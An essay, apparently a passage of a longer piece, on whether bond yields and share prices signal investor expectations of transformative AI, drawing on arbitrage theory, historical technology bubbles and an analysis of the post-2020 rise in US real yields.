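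The potential reward is large. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish), whose title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, estimates what bondholders would lose if yields rose by three percentage points, roughly the increase that Cotra's forecast implied. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury debt, which loses about 4% of its value for each point that yields rise, so they would lose about $2 trillion in total, or about $1 trillion if yields rose only on bonds with more than ten years to maturity. A single trader could capture only part of this, because a trader gains only on bonds sold before the price falls, and large sales push the price down before the trader has finished selling.

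### Why informed traders may leave a price wrong

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices cannot be perfectly efficient when information costs money to collect. Suppose some traders pay for research and the rest learn what they can from prices. If prices reflected everything the researchers had found, those who paid would do no better than those who didn't, so they would stop paying. Prices would then reflect no research, and traders could profit by paying for it again. Econlib, an economics website, likewise says that speculators have a reason to step in if prices are even slightly wrong. In equilibrium, prices are wrong by just enough for trading profits to cover the cost of the research.

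Larger errors can therefore survive when research takes longer to pay off. A discovery worth 30% is very profitable if other investors catch on within a year. If they take fifteen years, it earns 1.8% a year, and few funds would hire analysts to look for one.

Traders who have done the research may still run out of money. Most professionals invest for clients who can't judge the logic of a trade and go by recent results. In a 1997 model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny,

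money left to manage = starting money − a × loss

where a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, clients leave their money where it is, and a $100 million fund that loses $20 million has $80 million left. If a is 2, they withdraw another $20 million. The price is now further from its correct value, so the trade is more attractive than before, but the manager has only $60 million to put into it. Managers who foresee this make smaller bets from the start.

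Bond traders also have short horizons. In the comments on Chow and colleagues' essay, someone who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund wrote that nobody in that market was talking about AI raising growth, and that traders don't price even known events more than a year or two ahead. Another commenter wrote that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. Pension funds hold bonds for decades, but they use the payments to cover the pensions they owe. A fund that stopped planning for retirements after 2045 because the world might end before then would probably get into trouble with its regulator.

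The hedge fund trader's remark about AI is out of date. Central bankers now argue in public about what AI will do to interest rates, and Andrews and Farboodi find that Treasury yields move around the release of new models. In February 2026, share prices fell after an essay went viral in which the research firm Citrini imagined mass white-collar unemployment by 2028. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, although he wasn't convinced that the essay's economics were coherent. Investors are clearly paying attention to AI, but they may be reacting to bad arguments as well as good ones.

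### One trade from start to finish

Suppose an investor expects transformative AI and bets that long-term real rates will rise. The investor borrows and sells a 30-year zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity, hoping to buy it back later for less. This is called short selling. If the yield immediately rises by one percentage point, the price falls by

1 − e^(−30 × 0.01) = 26%

If the yield falls by one point instead, the price rises by 35%, so the investor would lose more from a fall in the yield than they would gain from an equal rise. The lender charges a fee and requires collateral, called margin. When the price rises, the lender asks for more margin, and an investor who can't provide it has to buy the bond back at the higher price.

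A short seller also bears a cost while waiting. A zero-coupon bond's price rises as its payment approaches, so at an unchanged real yield of 1.6%, it rises by 1.6% a year after inflation.

The table shows such a trade starting at the end of 2022, when the 30-year real yield was 1.6% and an inflation-linked claim to $100 in 2052 would have cost about $62. The investor sets aside as much money as the bond sold for, and all the cash just keeps up with inflation. Transformative AI arrives after ten years. Sometime before then, other investors come to expect it and the yield jumps by three percentage points.

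| Others change their minds after | Total gain | Gain per year | Years left to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 24% | 8 |
| 5 years | 48% | 8% | 5 |
| 9 years | 37% | 4% | 1 |
| Never | −17% | −2% | 0 |

The investor is right about AI in every row, but makes good money only if other people agree early. If safe rates fall to near zero during a boom, as in the model that Marginal Revolution describes, the investor loses even after everyone agrees.

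The actual trade did fairly well. The Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a yield of almost 3% in August 2026, which made the 2022 claim worth about $46 in 2022 dollars. The investor would have made about $16 on a stake of $62, a real gain of 26%, or 6.5% a year. Each further change of 0.1 points in the yield changes the total gain by about two percentage points. An investor who had set aside half as much would have doubled the return, but a sudden fall of 1.4 points in the yield would have wiped out the stake. Such a fall was a realistic danger, since the yield had been two points lower at the start of 2022.

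This profit doesn't show that investors have come to expect transformative AI, because government debt and monetary policy also move yields. The trade was also a poor way to make money from AI compared with buying shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Nvidia was worth roughly $400 billion in January 2023 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025.

For small investors, Chow and colleagues suggested funds that do the short selling for them. One aims to triple the daily gains from betting against long-term Treasury bonds, and they estimated that it would return 162% if yields rose by three points. A commenter objected that the same fund had lost about 85% over the previous decade. Someone who thought these two outcomes equally likely over the next decade would expect to earn about 3.3% a year, less than shares have usually returned. The bet is much better for people who expect yields to rise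 soon, because the 162% gain doesn't depend on how long the rise takes.

### Would the profit come in time?

Critics of the 2023 argument say that the bet ties up money until money no longer matters, whether AI brings extinction or a boom. Someone who holds the position just before a boom is about to become rich anyway and has little use for the profit. Nobody should pay much to take over the position then, so nobody should pay much for it a year earlier either, and so on back to the present. On this view, a short seller is betting on when other investors will notice that AI is close. Someone can consistently believe that AI is close and that others will notice too late. That person would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending doesn't affect interest rates.

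In the comments, Yudkowsky made a similar argument about extinction. He thinks that two years before AI kills people, they still won't agree that it is about to. If so, a low yield would show only that traders don't expect most people to be alarmed within the next couple of years.

Chow and colleagues reply that this objection would apply to any bet against a price, since the bettor always needs other people to agree eventually, and traders make such bets all the time. Prices can also converge years before transformative AI arrives. One commenter who defended the essay thought faster growth would most likely come first, along with dangers such as AI-enabled terrorism or war. Yields would then rise while traders still had time to enjoy their profits.

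The reply works well for a boom that builds over several years. With five years' warning, the investor in the table earns 8% a year and has five years to spend the money. But the reply omits a difference from ordinary trades, where a trader who is repeatedly right gets richer and attracts imitators until together they have enough money to set the price. Someone who is right about transformative AI might profit only once or twice before it arrives.

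The hedge fund trader also objected that if yields jumped on hopes for a boom ten years away, companies and home buyers would borrow less, the economy would weaken, and the Federal Reserve would cut its policy rate and buy bonds until yields came back down. The Fed could delay a rise this way. But if people were already spending more because they expected to be rich, lower rates would cause inflation, which the Fed also has to control.

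### How much money believers would need

In 2023, a commenter guessed that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly controlled less than $1 trillion. Another commenter put the world's wealth at about $460 trillion. By these estimates, these investors controlled less than about 0.2% of it.

In simple models with γ = 1, a bond's price reflects investors' average belief, weighted by wealth. Suppose some investors (believers) see a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives within thirty years and makes the bond's payment worthless, as in the short formula, while other investors see no chance. If believers own all the wealth, the 30-year yield rises by 3.3 points. It rises by 1.3 points if they own half, by 0.2 points if they own a tenth, and by less than a hundredth of a point if they own 0.2%.

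The Fed's bond purchases also indicate how much money it takes to move yields. In 2013 John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, summarised research finding that buying $600 billion of bonds lowered the ten-year Treasury yield by about 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points. If sales have the opposite effect, raising the yield by three percentage points would take sales of $7 trillion to $12 trillion, and probably more today because the market has grown. Some traders made fortunes by betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, but as Yudkowsky points out, they had too little money to move the broader market beforehand.

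Chow and colleagues argue that the best-informed investors should have the most influence on prices because they have the most to gain from trading, so prices don't simply follow the majority. Prices can also change with very little trading, because investors who agree on what a piece of news means all change the price they are willing to accept. Some large investors already believed in short timelines in 2023. The asset manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

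In an example from Chow and colleagues, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% in 1954 after the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests. Shares in producers of other metals that the bombs might have contained stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly concluded that the bombs contained lithium, which the government had kept secret. Only a few people can have known this, yet the price reflected it. But lithium producers were small companies, and few investors strongly doubted them. Treasury bonds trade in one of the world's largest markets, where investors who dismiss AGI will buy whatever believers sell. A small, well-informed group can set a price when few investors disagree, but it needs enormous wealth when most do. Believers are richer than in 2023. Halperin says that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars because they expect another industrial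 revolution, but much of that money goes into building AI companies.

Incentives within the finance industry may also discourage traders from correcting a wrong price. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' companion essay about share prices pointed out that funds reward employees for picking assets that do better than others. Nobody pays an analyst to work out whether the chance that the world will end is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to spend now. Such advice would also cost the fund money, since clients who spend more invest less.

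The companion essay contains a possible answer. Real interest rates affect the price of every asset, so a wrong rate should create chances to profit everywhere. But an analyst can value a company using the interest rate from the bond market without asking whether it is right. A wrong rate distorts the values of similar companies in similar ways, so the analyst can still pick the better one and earn a bonus.

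### July 1914 and February 2020

Writers had warned of a great European war for years before 1914. Bond prices in London hardly moved for more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June. Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Consols, Britain's perpetual government bonds, lost about 7% in the second half of July, and the Dow Jones average of American shares fell 6.9% on 30 July alone. The Bank of England raised its lending rate from 3% to 10% in three days.

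Investors may have been reasonable to stay calm, since crises over Morocco and the Balkans had ended without a general war and this one might have too. But prices moved only when war was days away, which fits the hedge fund trader's description of how far ahead traders look. The London and New York stock exchanges then closed on 31 July, and share trading didn't resume until December in New York and January in London. Someone who had bet on war in June and waited for prices to hit bottom would have had to wait months to close the position.

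The warnings in 2020 were more specific. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued on 26 January that people should worry about the new coronavirus, and by early February some of its readers were stocking up on supplies. The S&P 500 index of American shares still reached a record on 19 February, then fell 34% by 23 March.

Commenters on the 2023 essay disagreed about whether investors were slow. One, who had published an article about the virus on 6 February, thought that investors did substantially worse than the people around her. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading abroad. The danger was also less obvious in January than it seems now. In a mid-January forecasting tournament, only one participant thought it more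 likely than not that the virus would kill 10,000 people. Even if the critics are right, investors were only a few weeks late.

Foreseeing the pandemic helped with some trades more than others. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, bought options that would pay off if shares fell, and made a large profit, though he later reported losing almost all of it. Real yields were much harder to predict. The ten-year TIPS yield jumped by about a percentage point in mid-March, as investors rushed to raise cash, and was below zero again by April. Yudkowsky uses this period to argue that knowing about an event in advance isn't enough to predict interest rates, which also depend on how the Fed and everyone else respond.

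### When to trust the price

A price is trustworthy on a question like this if the public will see proof before traders have to give up waiting, which for most fund managers means within a year or two. Traders must also be able to collect their winnings and have a use for them. They need to know which way the price will move, as they did in 2020 for shares but not for real yields. The people who understand the news also need enough money to outweigh those who don't believe it, unless the news is clear enough to convince nearly everyone.

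Long-term yields come closest to meeting these conditions when the boom is only a few years away and will show up in economic statistics. If growth jumped to 30% in 2028 and yields rose with it, bondholders would suffer huge losses soon enough to matter to ordinary fund managers. A low yield is therefore good evidence that investors don't expect such a boom, and some evidence that it won't happen.

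Yields may stay low ahead of a boom in the 2040s simply because hardly anyone is paid to think that far ahead. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says that markets don't foresee explosive growth in the next five or ten years, or "maybe even the next 20 years". The 20-year claim assumes a lot of foresight from traders who rarely look more than two years ahead. Yields are least informative about AI that has little effect on the economy until shortly before it takes over, because neither growth figures nor public alarm would give traders a chance to profit first. Chow and colleagues allow for such limits in general terms in their November 2023 paper, where they say that real rates can forecast transformative AI "to the extent that financial markets are efficient information aggregators".

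## Comparing with how markets priced earlier technologies

How investors priced earlier technologies gives some idea of how much to trust prices now. That record is easy to misread because people confuse three questions: whether investors noticed that a technology mattered, whether they judged correctly how much it mattered, and whether they picked the companies that would profit from it. Only the first two matter much for interest rates, because someone who buys a government bond needs a view of the whole economy's growth but doesn't need to know which railway or AI company will pay dividends.

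### British railways

People who bought British railway shares in the 1840s had an encouraging precedent. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. The 1840s mania was at least twice as large, and Odlyzko estimates that it cost the equivalent of $4 trillion to $5 trillion in today's American economy. Almost all of the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, but by 1850 they had fallen about two thirds from their peak.

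*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that investors could have known better, because trustworthy figures showed that there wouldn't be enough demand for all the new railway lines. But in autumn 1845 the most prominent sceptics, including *The Times*, focused on how the shares were paid for. Shareholders paid in instalments as construction went on, and the sceptics warned that these payments would drain the money market and push share prices down. When prices did fall, shareholders could blame the instalments and wait for a recovery, without asking how many passengers the new lines would attract.

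It would be unfair to expect too much of these markets. Odlyzko (2016) stresses how little anyone knew early on about how far the technology would improve or how much people would use it. Few people held correct views, and he thinks central planners would probably have built an even less efficient network.

Investors had clearly noticed railways, but they overestimated how many lines could pay for themselves. That mistake was compatible with railways transforming the country. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles whether the mania was worth its cost. They were less positive than the usual story, in which some investors lose their money but Britain gets its railways.

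### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

By 1929 about two thirds of American homes had electricity, so investors already knew it had caught on. Real share prices fell by 80% over the next three years, and people often cite this as proof that investors had been too optimistic about new technology.

In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) estimated how much investors paid for companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. They paid significantly more in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of the inventions. If they had mainly overpaid for inventions, the 1929 crash should have reduced the value of patents more than that of factories and machines, but Nicholas found no significant difference. Investors may still have overpaid for everything, but the results suggest they could tell good inventions from bad ones.

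Radio shows how little a stock crash can reveal about a technology. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America lost about 98% of their value between 1929 and 1932, but the share of American homes with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. Someone who bought at the peak could have correctly predicted radio's spread and still lost nearly all of their investment, largely because of a depression that had little to do with radio.

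### The internet

Netscape, the first internet company to sell shares to the public, did so in August 1995, when the web had about 23,000 servers. By mid-2001 the web had 30 million. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had fallen back to its 1996 level by October 2002.

Investors noticed the internet early, but many relied on bad figures about its growth. Executives at the telecom company WorldCom said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over five years, traffic would grow more than 300,000-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. Sceptics published the correct data, but this had little effect on share prices.

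Investors were right to expect an effect on the whole economy. Productivity growth, averaged over three years, rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, although it slowed again later in the decade. Klein found that real interest rates had risen during the 1990s boom, so bond investors may have expected the effect too.

Investors did badly at picking which internet companies would succeed. In January 2000 AOL, then the leading internet provider, announced that it would buy Time Warner with about $182 billion of its own shares, and the merger became a well-known failure. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% before the company became one of the most valuable in the world. Google's shares were not publicly traded until 2004.

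### Can a boom and crash be rational?

Uncertainty about growth can justify a high share price, so a later crash doesn't prove that investors were irrational. The $100 share from the first section is in a company whose payments grow by 2% a year. If growth were instead equally likely to be 0% or 4%, and investors still discounted at 7%, the share would be worth $119, the average of $71 and $167. If investors then learned that growth would be 2%, the price would fall to $100, even though $119 was reasonable given what they knew before.

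This idea comes from earlier work by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies it to AI companies and concludes that their share prices should fall relative to profits as AI's importance becomes clearer.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, add another mechanism:

1. A new technology appears, and a few small firms try it. Nobody knows how much it would raise productivity if the whole economy used it.
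2. The small firms do well. Investors expect higher profits, so the firms' shares rise. The technology might still disappoint, but that would hurt only these firms, and investors who own a little of everything can ignore the danger.
3. Adoption across the economy becomes likely. Everybody's wealth now depends on how well the technology works, and spreading money across companies no longer gives protection. Investors want a higher return for bearing this risk, so they pay less for the same expected profits.
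4. Eventually this effect outweighs the good news, and share prices fall, most of all for the firms that started with the technology.

Other firms adopt the technology only if the expected gain justifies the cost and the risk. In an example with twelve years left to benefit, a risk aversion coefficient γ of 4, switching costs of 10% of capital and an uncertainty of three percentage points about the yearly productivity gain, they need to expect a gain of at least 2.4 points. For any given belief about the technology, adoption lowers the new firms' share price:

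price if everyone adopts now / price if nobody ever adopts = e^(−γA²s²)

Here s is the uncertainty about the yearly gain, and A is roughly the number of years over which the gain builds up. In the example, A is about 9 because productivity takes time to rise. Adoption lowers the price by 26%, which would cancel the effect of raising the expected yearly gain by more than three percentage points.

Pástor and Veronesi found that the Nasdaq's beta, which measures how much the index tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%, doubled from 1 to 2 between 1997 and mid-2002. They expected such a rise if the internet's risks were spreading to the whole economy. They also found that the beta of American railroad shares rose sharply in the 1850s, and that these shares fell more than others before and during 1857. But there was also a financial panic in 1857, which would have hit heavily indebted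 railroads hardest anyway.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise a serious objection in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the model using the original code and standard settings, and found that share prices crash only if the decision whether to adopt the technology must be made on one fixed date. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change adoption from unlikely to almost certain, so prices lose the whole 26% at once. If firms can adopt whenever they like, the probability of adoption rises gradually, good news always outweighs the added risk, and share prices climb throughout the revolution. Pástor and Veronesi had described the two versions as very similar, but for the flexible version they reported only share prices relative to the firms' capital. That ratio can fall while prices rise, because the capital grows faster.

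Gutierrez and Ready also found that profitability fell substantially along with share prices in the dot-com crash. If the added risk had caused the crash, prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising, so bad news about profits is the more likely cause. This objection doesn't affect the simpler argument about uncertain growth, so a future crash in AI shares wouldn't prove that investors had been foolish or that AI had failed.

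### Lithium and other hidden knowledge

Armen Alchian's discovery that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium is the best-known case of an outsider learning a secret from share prices. Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, where the engineers refused to tell him which metal the bomb used. He looked up which companies produced each candidate metal, asked a broker for their share prices and saw that only the Lithium Corporation of America's was rising sharply. RAND made him withdraw his memo about it.

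The memo is lost, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old newspapers.

| Date | Lithium Corporation share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 | Low point for the year |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.13 | |
| 26 February 1954 | $8.88 | Last trading day before the first US test of a lithium-fuelled bomb |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.13 | Newspapers had reported a record hydrogen blast nine days earlier |
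| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | |

The 73% rise in the two months before the test would be expected if people were trading on inside knowledge, which was still legal. Such traders could expect to profit within months, so the limits to arbitrage were much weaker than for a bet on AI in the 2040s.

Lithium wasn't a well-kept secret, though. *Popular Science* had suggested in 1952 that it might be "the H Bomb metal", and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb. Alchian recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, but they didn't reach $13 until after the test. Shares of the other candidates in Newhard's comparison also rose, by 61% to 64% during 1954, compared with 43% for the Dow Jones average.

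Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, examined share prices in the last months of 1953, when Alchian said he had watched them. Lithium Corporation's shares made unusually large gains from mid-November to mid-December, but the result weakens if the baseline period ends a month earlier. If the baseline also includes the rest of 1954, no unusual gains appear until late March 1954. Earnings could also explain the gains. On 30 November the company reported nine-month profits of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier, and some traders may have known this in advance.

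The share price pointed to the right metal, but the evidence that it reflected secret knowledge is weaker than the story suggests. Investors also judged the size of the market better than the profits in it. The company's sales grew about fivefold between 1953 and 1956, close to the rise in its share price during 1954, but its annual profit less than doubled.

Patents provide a much larger sample. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2012), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated each patent's value from how its owner's share price moved when news of the patent came out. These estimates predicted companies' growth considerably better than citation-weighted patent counts did. In the published version, which covers patents from 1926 to 2010, patents with larger share price reactions tended to receive more citations later. Investors can therefore recognise important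 inventions before most other inventors have built on them.

Markets price new technologies less accurately during bubbles. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche studied more than a million patents and found that during a bubble, an invention raises its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' share prices hardly fall, even though their profits suffer. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about which firms will succeed. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion that only one of them can win. If each company's shareholders give it a 40% chance of winning, the five together are worth $200 billion, even though everyone has judged the size of the market correctly. The combined value of AI companies could exaggerate investors' hopes for AI in the same way.

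### Bond yields during the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent for government bonds. It changed the world economy, but British consols yielded about 3% in the early 1750s and about 3% again by the mid-1840s. The yield rose in between, reaching about 6% in the worst years of the wars with France in the late 1790s.

Bond investors had little growth to price in during the Industrial Revolution, so yields from the period don't show that they missed it. Growth in output per person took decades to rise from less than half a percent a year to about 1%. If real rates rise by about half a percentage point for each extra point of growth, as in Chow and colleagues' cross-country data, yields should have risen by less than half a point. Wartime borrowing moved them by several times as much. Britain was also off the gold standard from 1797 to 1821, so part of the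 change in yields reflects fear of inflation.

Investors probably didn't foresee that growth would last, since even leading economists of the time, such as David Ricardo, expected it to fade. But yields would have been much the same if they had. Growth of 20% or 30% a year would be a far easier test, but no country has ever provided one.

### The technologies that failed

People choose historical examples knowing how they ended, and this can bias the record in either direction. Suppose investors consider ten new technologies, each with a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion and otherwise worth nothing. They pay the expected value of $10 billion for each. One succeeds and its value rises tenfold, while the other nine become worthless. A historian of great inventions would study the success and conclude that investors underestimate new technology, while a historian of bubbles would study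 the failures and conclude that investors overestimate it.

Lists of technological revolutions leave out technologies that fell short of expectations, such as 3D printing. Shares in 3D Systems, a leading maker of the printers, lost more than 90% of their value in the two years after January 2014, and 3D printers never became the factory in every home that had been promised. The railway mania of the 1830s is missing from lists of bubbles because it ended well.

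Pástor and Veronesi measured the bias in their model by simulating 50,000 histories. Shares earned, on average across all the histories, exactly the return investors had expected. The boom and crash appeared only when they selected the histories in which the whole economy adopted the technology.

### AI since 2022

Investors were slow to see how much money AI would make for Nvidia, and its share price moved only months ahead of its revenue. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, but Nvidia's shares fell by half in 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, the shares rose by about 80% in six months, while Nvidia's sales were still lower than a year earlier. In May 2023 the company forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, when analysts expected about $7 billion, and the shares jumped another 24% in a day.

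Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $81.61 billion by June 2026, according to *Jensen Huang's Huge AI Prediction Has Just One Tiny Problem* (South, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about 80% of its January 2023 market value.

The January 2023 price also limits how likely investors can have thought such a boom was. By October 2025 Nvidia was worth more than twelve times as much. If investors wanted a return of 10% a year, they can't have given that outcome more than about a 10% chance, even if they thought the company would otherwise become worthless. They may still have been right, since unlikely things happen and Nvidia is a well-known example because it rose so much. Its profits grew even faster than its share price, so enthusiasm alone can't explain the rise. Gutierrez and Ready likewise find that AI firms' share prices and profitability have risen together.

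Investors also took time to identify the losers. Students had been using ChatGPT for five months before shares in Chegg, which sold homework help, fell by almost half in one day in May 2023. The shares fell after Chegg's chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing growth in new customers.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

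| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for AI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median AI researcher's date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters' combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
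| Largest AI company's yearly revenue in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's own median revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high. AI's abilities also improved more slowly than the boldest forecasts predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

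Share prices are harder to score than forecasts, but they also seem to have been too low. Nvidia was worth about $2.6 trillion at the end of March 2025, near the start of the period Todd covers, and almost twice that by October. Part of the rise was a recovery from worries about tariffs and cheap Chinese AI models. The rest suggests that investors, like superforecasters, expected too little of AI, and there is no sign that investors knew anything about it that the experts didn't.

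24/7 Wall St.'s *Two AI researchers set a 2029 deadline that markets aren't pricing in* (2026) summarises a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself through software alone within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Although they disagree about almost everything else, both think investors are still too sceptical that AI will transform civilisation.

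For bonds, however, the forecasts that matter most are about economic growth. Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A bond investor who ignored AI would have been roughly right about growth, despite being badly wrong about mathematics. But 18 months is a short test for a 30-year bond, whose price depends mostly on what happens in the 2030s and 2040s.

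## Separating AI from the other causes of the rise in real yields since 2020

The 30-year US real yield rose 3.4 percentage points, from −0.4% in late 2021 to 3.0% in July 2026. Chow and colleagues calculate that belief in Cotra's forecast would add slightly less, 3.1 points. But governments, technology companies, the Federal Reserve and a war in the Middle East also pushed yields up during these years, and more than half of the rise came before ChatGPT existed, so the similarity between the two numbers doesn't show that bond investors have come to share the forecast.

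### Yields since January 2020

The table gives monthly averages for 2020 to 2023 and single days for 2026, all in percent.

| Date | 10-year nominal | 10-year real | 30-year nominal | 30-year real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| November 2021 | 1.6 | −1.1 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| October 2023 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 31 July 2026 | 4.75 | 2.47 | 5.27 | 3.03 |
| 5 October 2026 (peak of nominal yields) | 5.31 | | 5.66 | about 3.4 |
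| 23 November 2026 | 4.92 | | 5.30 | about 3.05 |
| 2 December 2026 | 5.07 | 2.91 | | |

The July figures come from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026), and the December ones from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The last two 30-year real yields are estimates that assume 30-year breakeven inflation stayed between 2.2% and 2.3%, its usual range over the previous two years according to TipsWatch.

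The timing limits how much of the rise AI can explain. In the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the real yield averaged 1.60% in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. About two percentage points of the 3.5-point rise therefore came before most investors thought about AI. The yield reached 2.48% in October 2023 and was still only 2.49% in September 2025, despite two years of rapid AI progress. It then rose another half point by the end of July 2026.

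Real yields rose in Europe too. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that British and German 10-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade. A fund manager it quoted thought defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI spending. The shared rise counts against explanations that involve only the United States, such as doubts about Congress. It is weaker evidence on whether AI is a cause, because savers can move money across borders, so spending on American data centres would raise German yields as well. A worldwide belief in transformative AI would also raise them.

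### Removing inflation and the term premium

Inflation explains little of the rise in nominal yields. Between January 2020 and July 2026, the 30-year nominal yield rose by about 3.1 percentage points and the real yield by 2.6, so breakeven inflation, the gap between them, rose by about half a point. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) compares 10-year Treasury and TIPS yields and finds that most of the increase since late February 2026 was also in real rates.

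The term premium, the extra compensation investors receive for risk, explains much more. Christensen and Rudebusch report average daily changes in yields between January 2020 and September 2025. Multiplied by the number of days, these imply that the real yield for a five-year loan starting in five years rose by about two percentage points. Their four estimates of the natural rate, which cover the same future years but exclude the term premium, rose by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. By these estimates, the term premium accounts for more than half of the increase, although other methods of estimating it might give a different share.

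Removing the premium also removes part of the effect of technology companies' long-term borrowing.

### Matching the natural rate to dated news

Christensen and Rudebusch then tested whether the natural rate had risen around important news. They used a method from Sebastian Hillenbrand, which adds up only the changes over the three trading days around each event. If fiscal news had pushed the natural rate up, the total for the days around fiscal news should be close to the whole rise.

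The 52 fiscal events run from pandemic relief in 2020 to the tax cuts of 2025, and include votes, elections, surprise deals and official cost estimates. The 26 AI events are major model releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, starting with ChatGPT. The table shows how far, in basis points, each estimate of the natural rate had moved from its 2020–21 low by 30 September 2025.

| Data used | Premiums removed | All days | Fiscal windows | AI windows | Fed meeting windows |
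|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury and TIPS yields | Term | +96 | +17 | −27 | −31 |
| Treasury and TIPS yields, forecaster surveys | Term and liquidity | +147 | +34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS prices | Term | +123 | +18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS prices | Term and liquidity | +100 | +21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | | +116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |

The models that use only TIPS prices don't need to model inflation, which behaved strangely after the pandemic. All four models show the same direction of change in every column. Surveys of professional forecasters also show a rise of about one percentage point since 2020, so the increase itself is probably genuine.

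About a fifth of the rise in real yields occurred in windows around fiscal events. These windows make up about a tenth of all trading days since January 2020, so some of the rise would fall in them by chance, and the average daily change in yields within them doesn't differ significantly from zero. Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately included many fiscal events and think their estimate is towards the upper end.

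This result applies only to the natural rate, not to yields. The ordinary 10-year Treasury yield rose by 65 basis points in the fiscal windows, about 30% of its total increase over the period. Projected federal debt rose by about 20% of GDP over the same years, so the yield rose by roughly three basis points for each percentage point of GDP in added debt, in line with earlier research. An earlier study by Roberto Gomez-Cram, Howard Kung and Hanno Lustig, which used the same method up to October 2023, found that 10-year TIPS yields rose by about half a percentage point around fiscal news. Deficits may therefore have raised yields mainly through the term premium.

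All four estimates fell in the AI windows, and the declines are spread fairly evenly across the dates. One is statistically significant at the usual 5% level and two more only at a weaker level. Summed over all 75 AI days, a typical estimate has a margin of error of about 28 basis points either way. The true change behind an estimated fall of 27 points could therefore be close to zero or a fall twice as large, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with a sizeable increase.

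Investors might wait to act on their conclusions about AI and deficits until a Federal Reserve meeting draws attention to the long run, in which case long-term yields would move mainly around those meetings. Essentially the whole decline in long-term yields from the late 1980s to 2020 did occur in the windows around Fed meetings, but none of the rise since 2020 has occurred in those windows.

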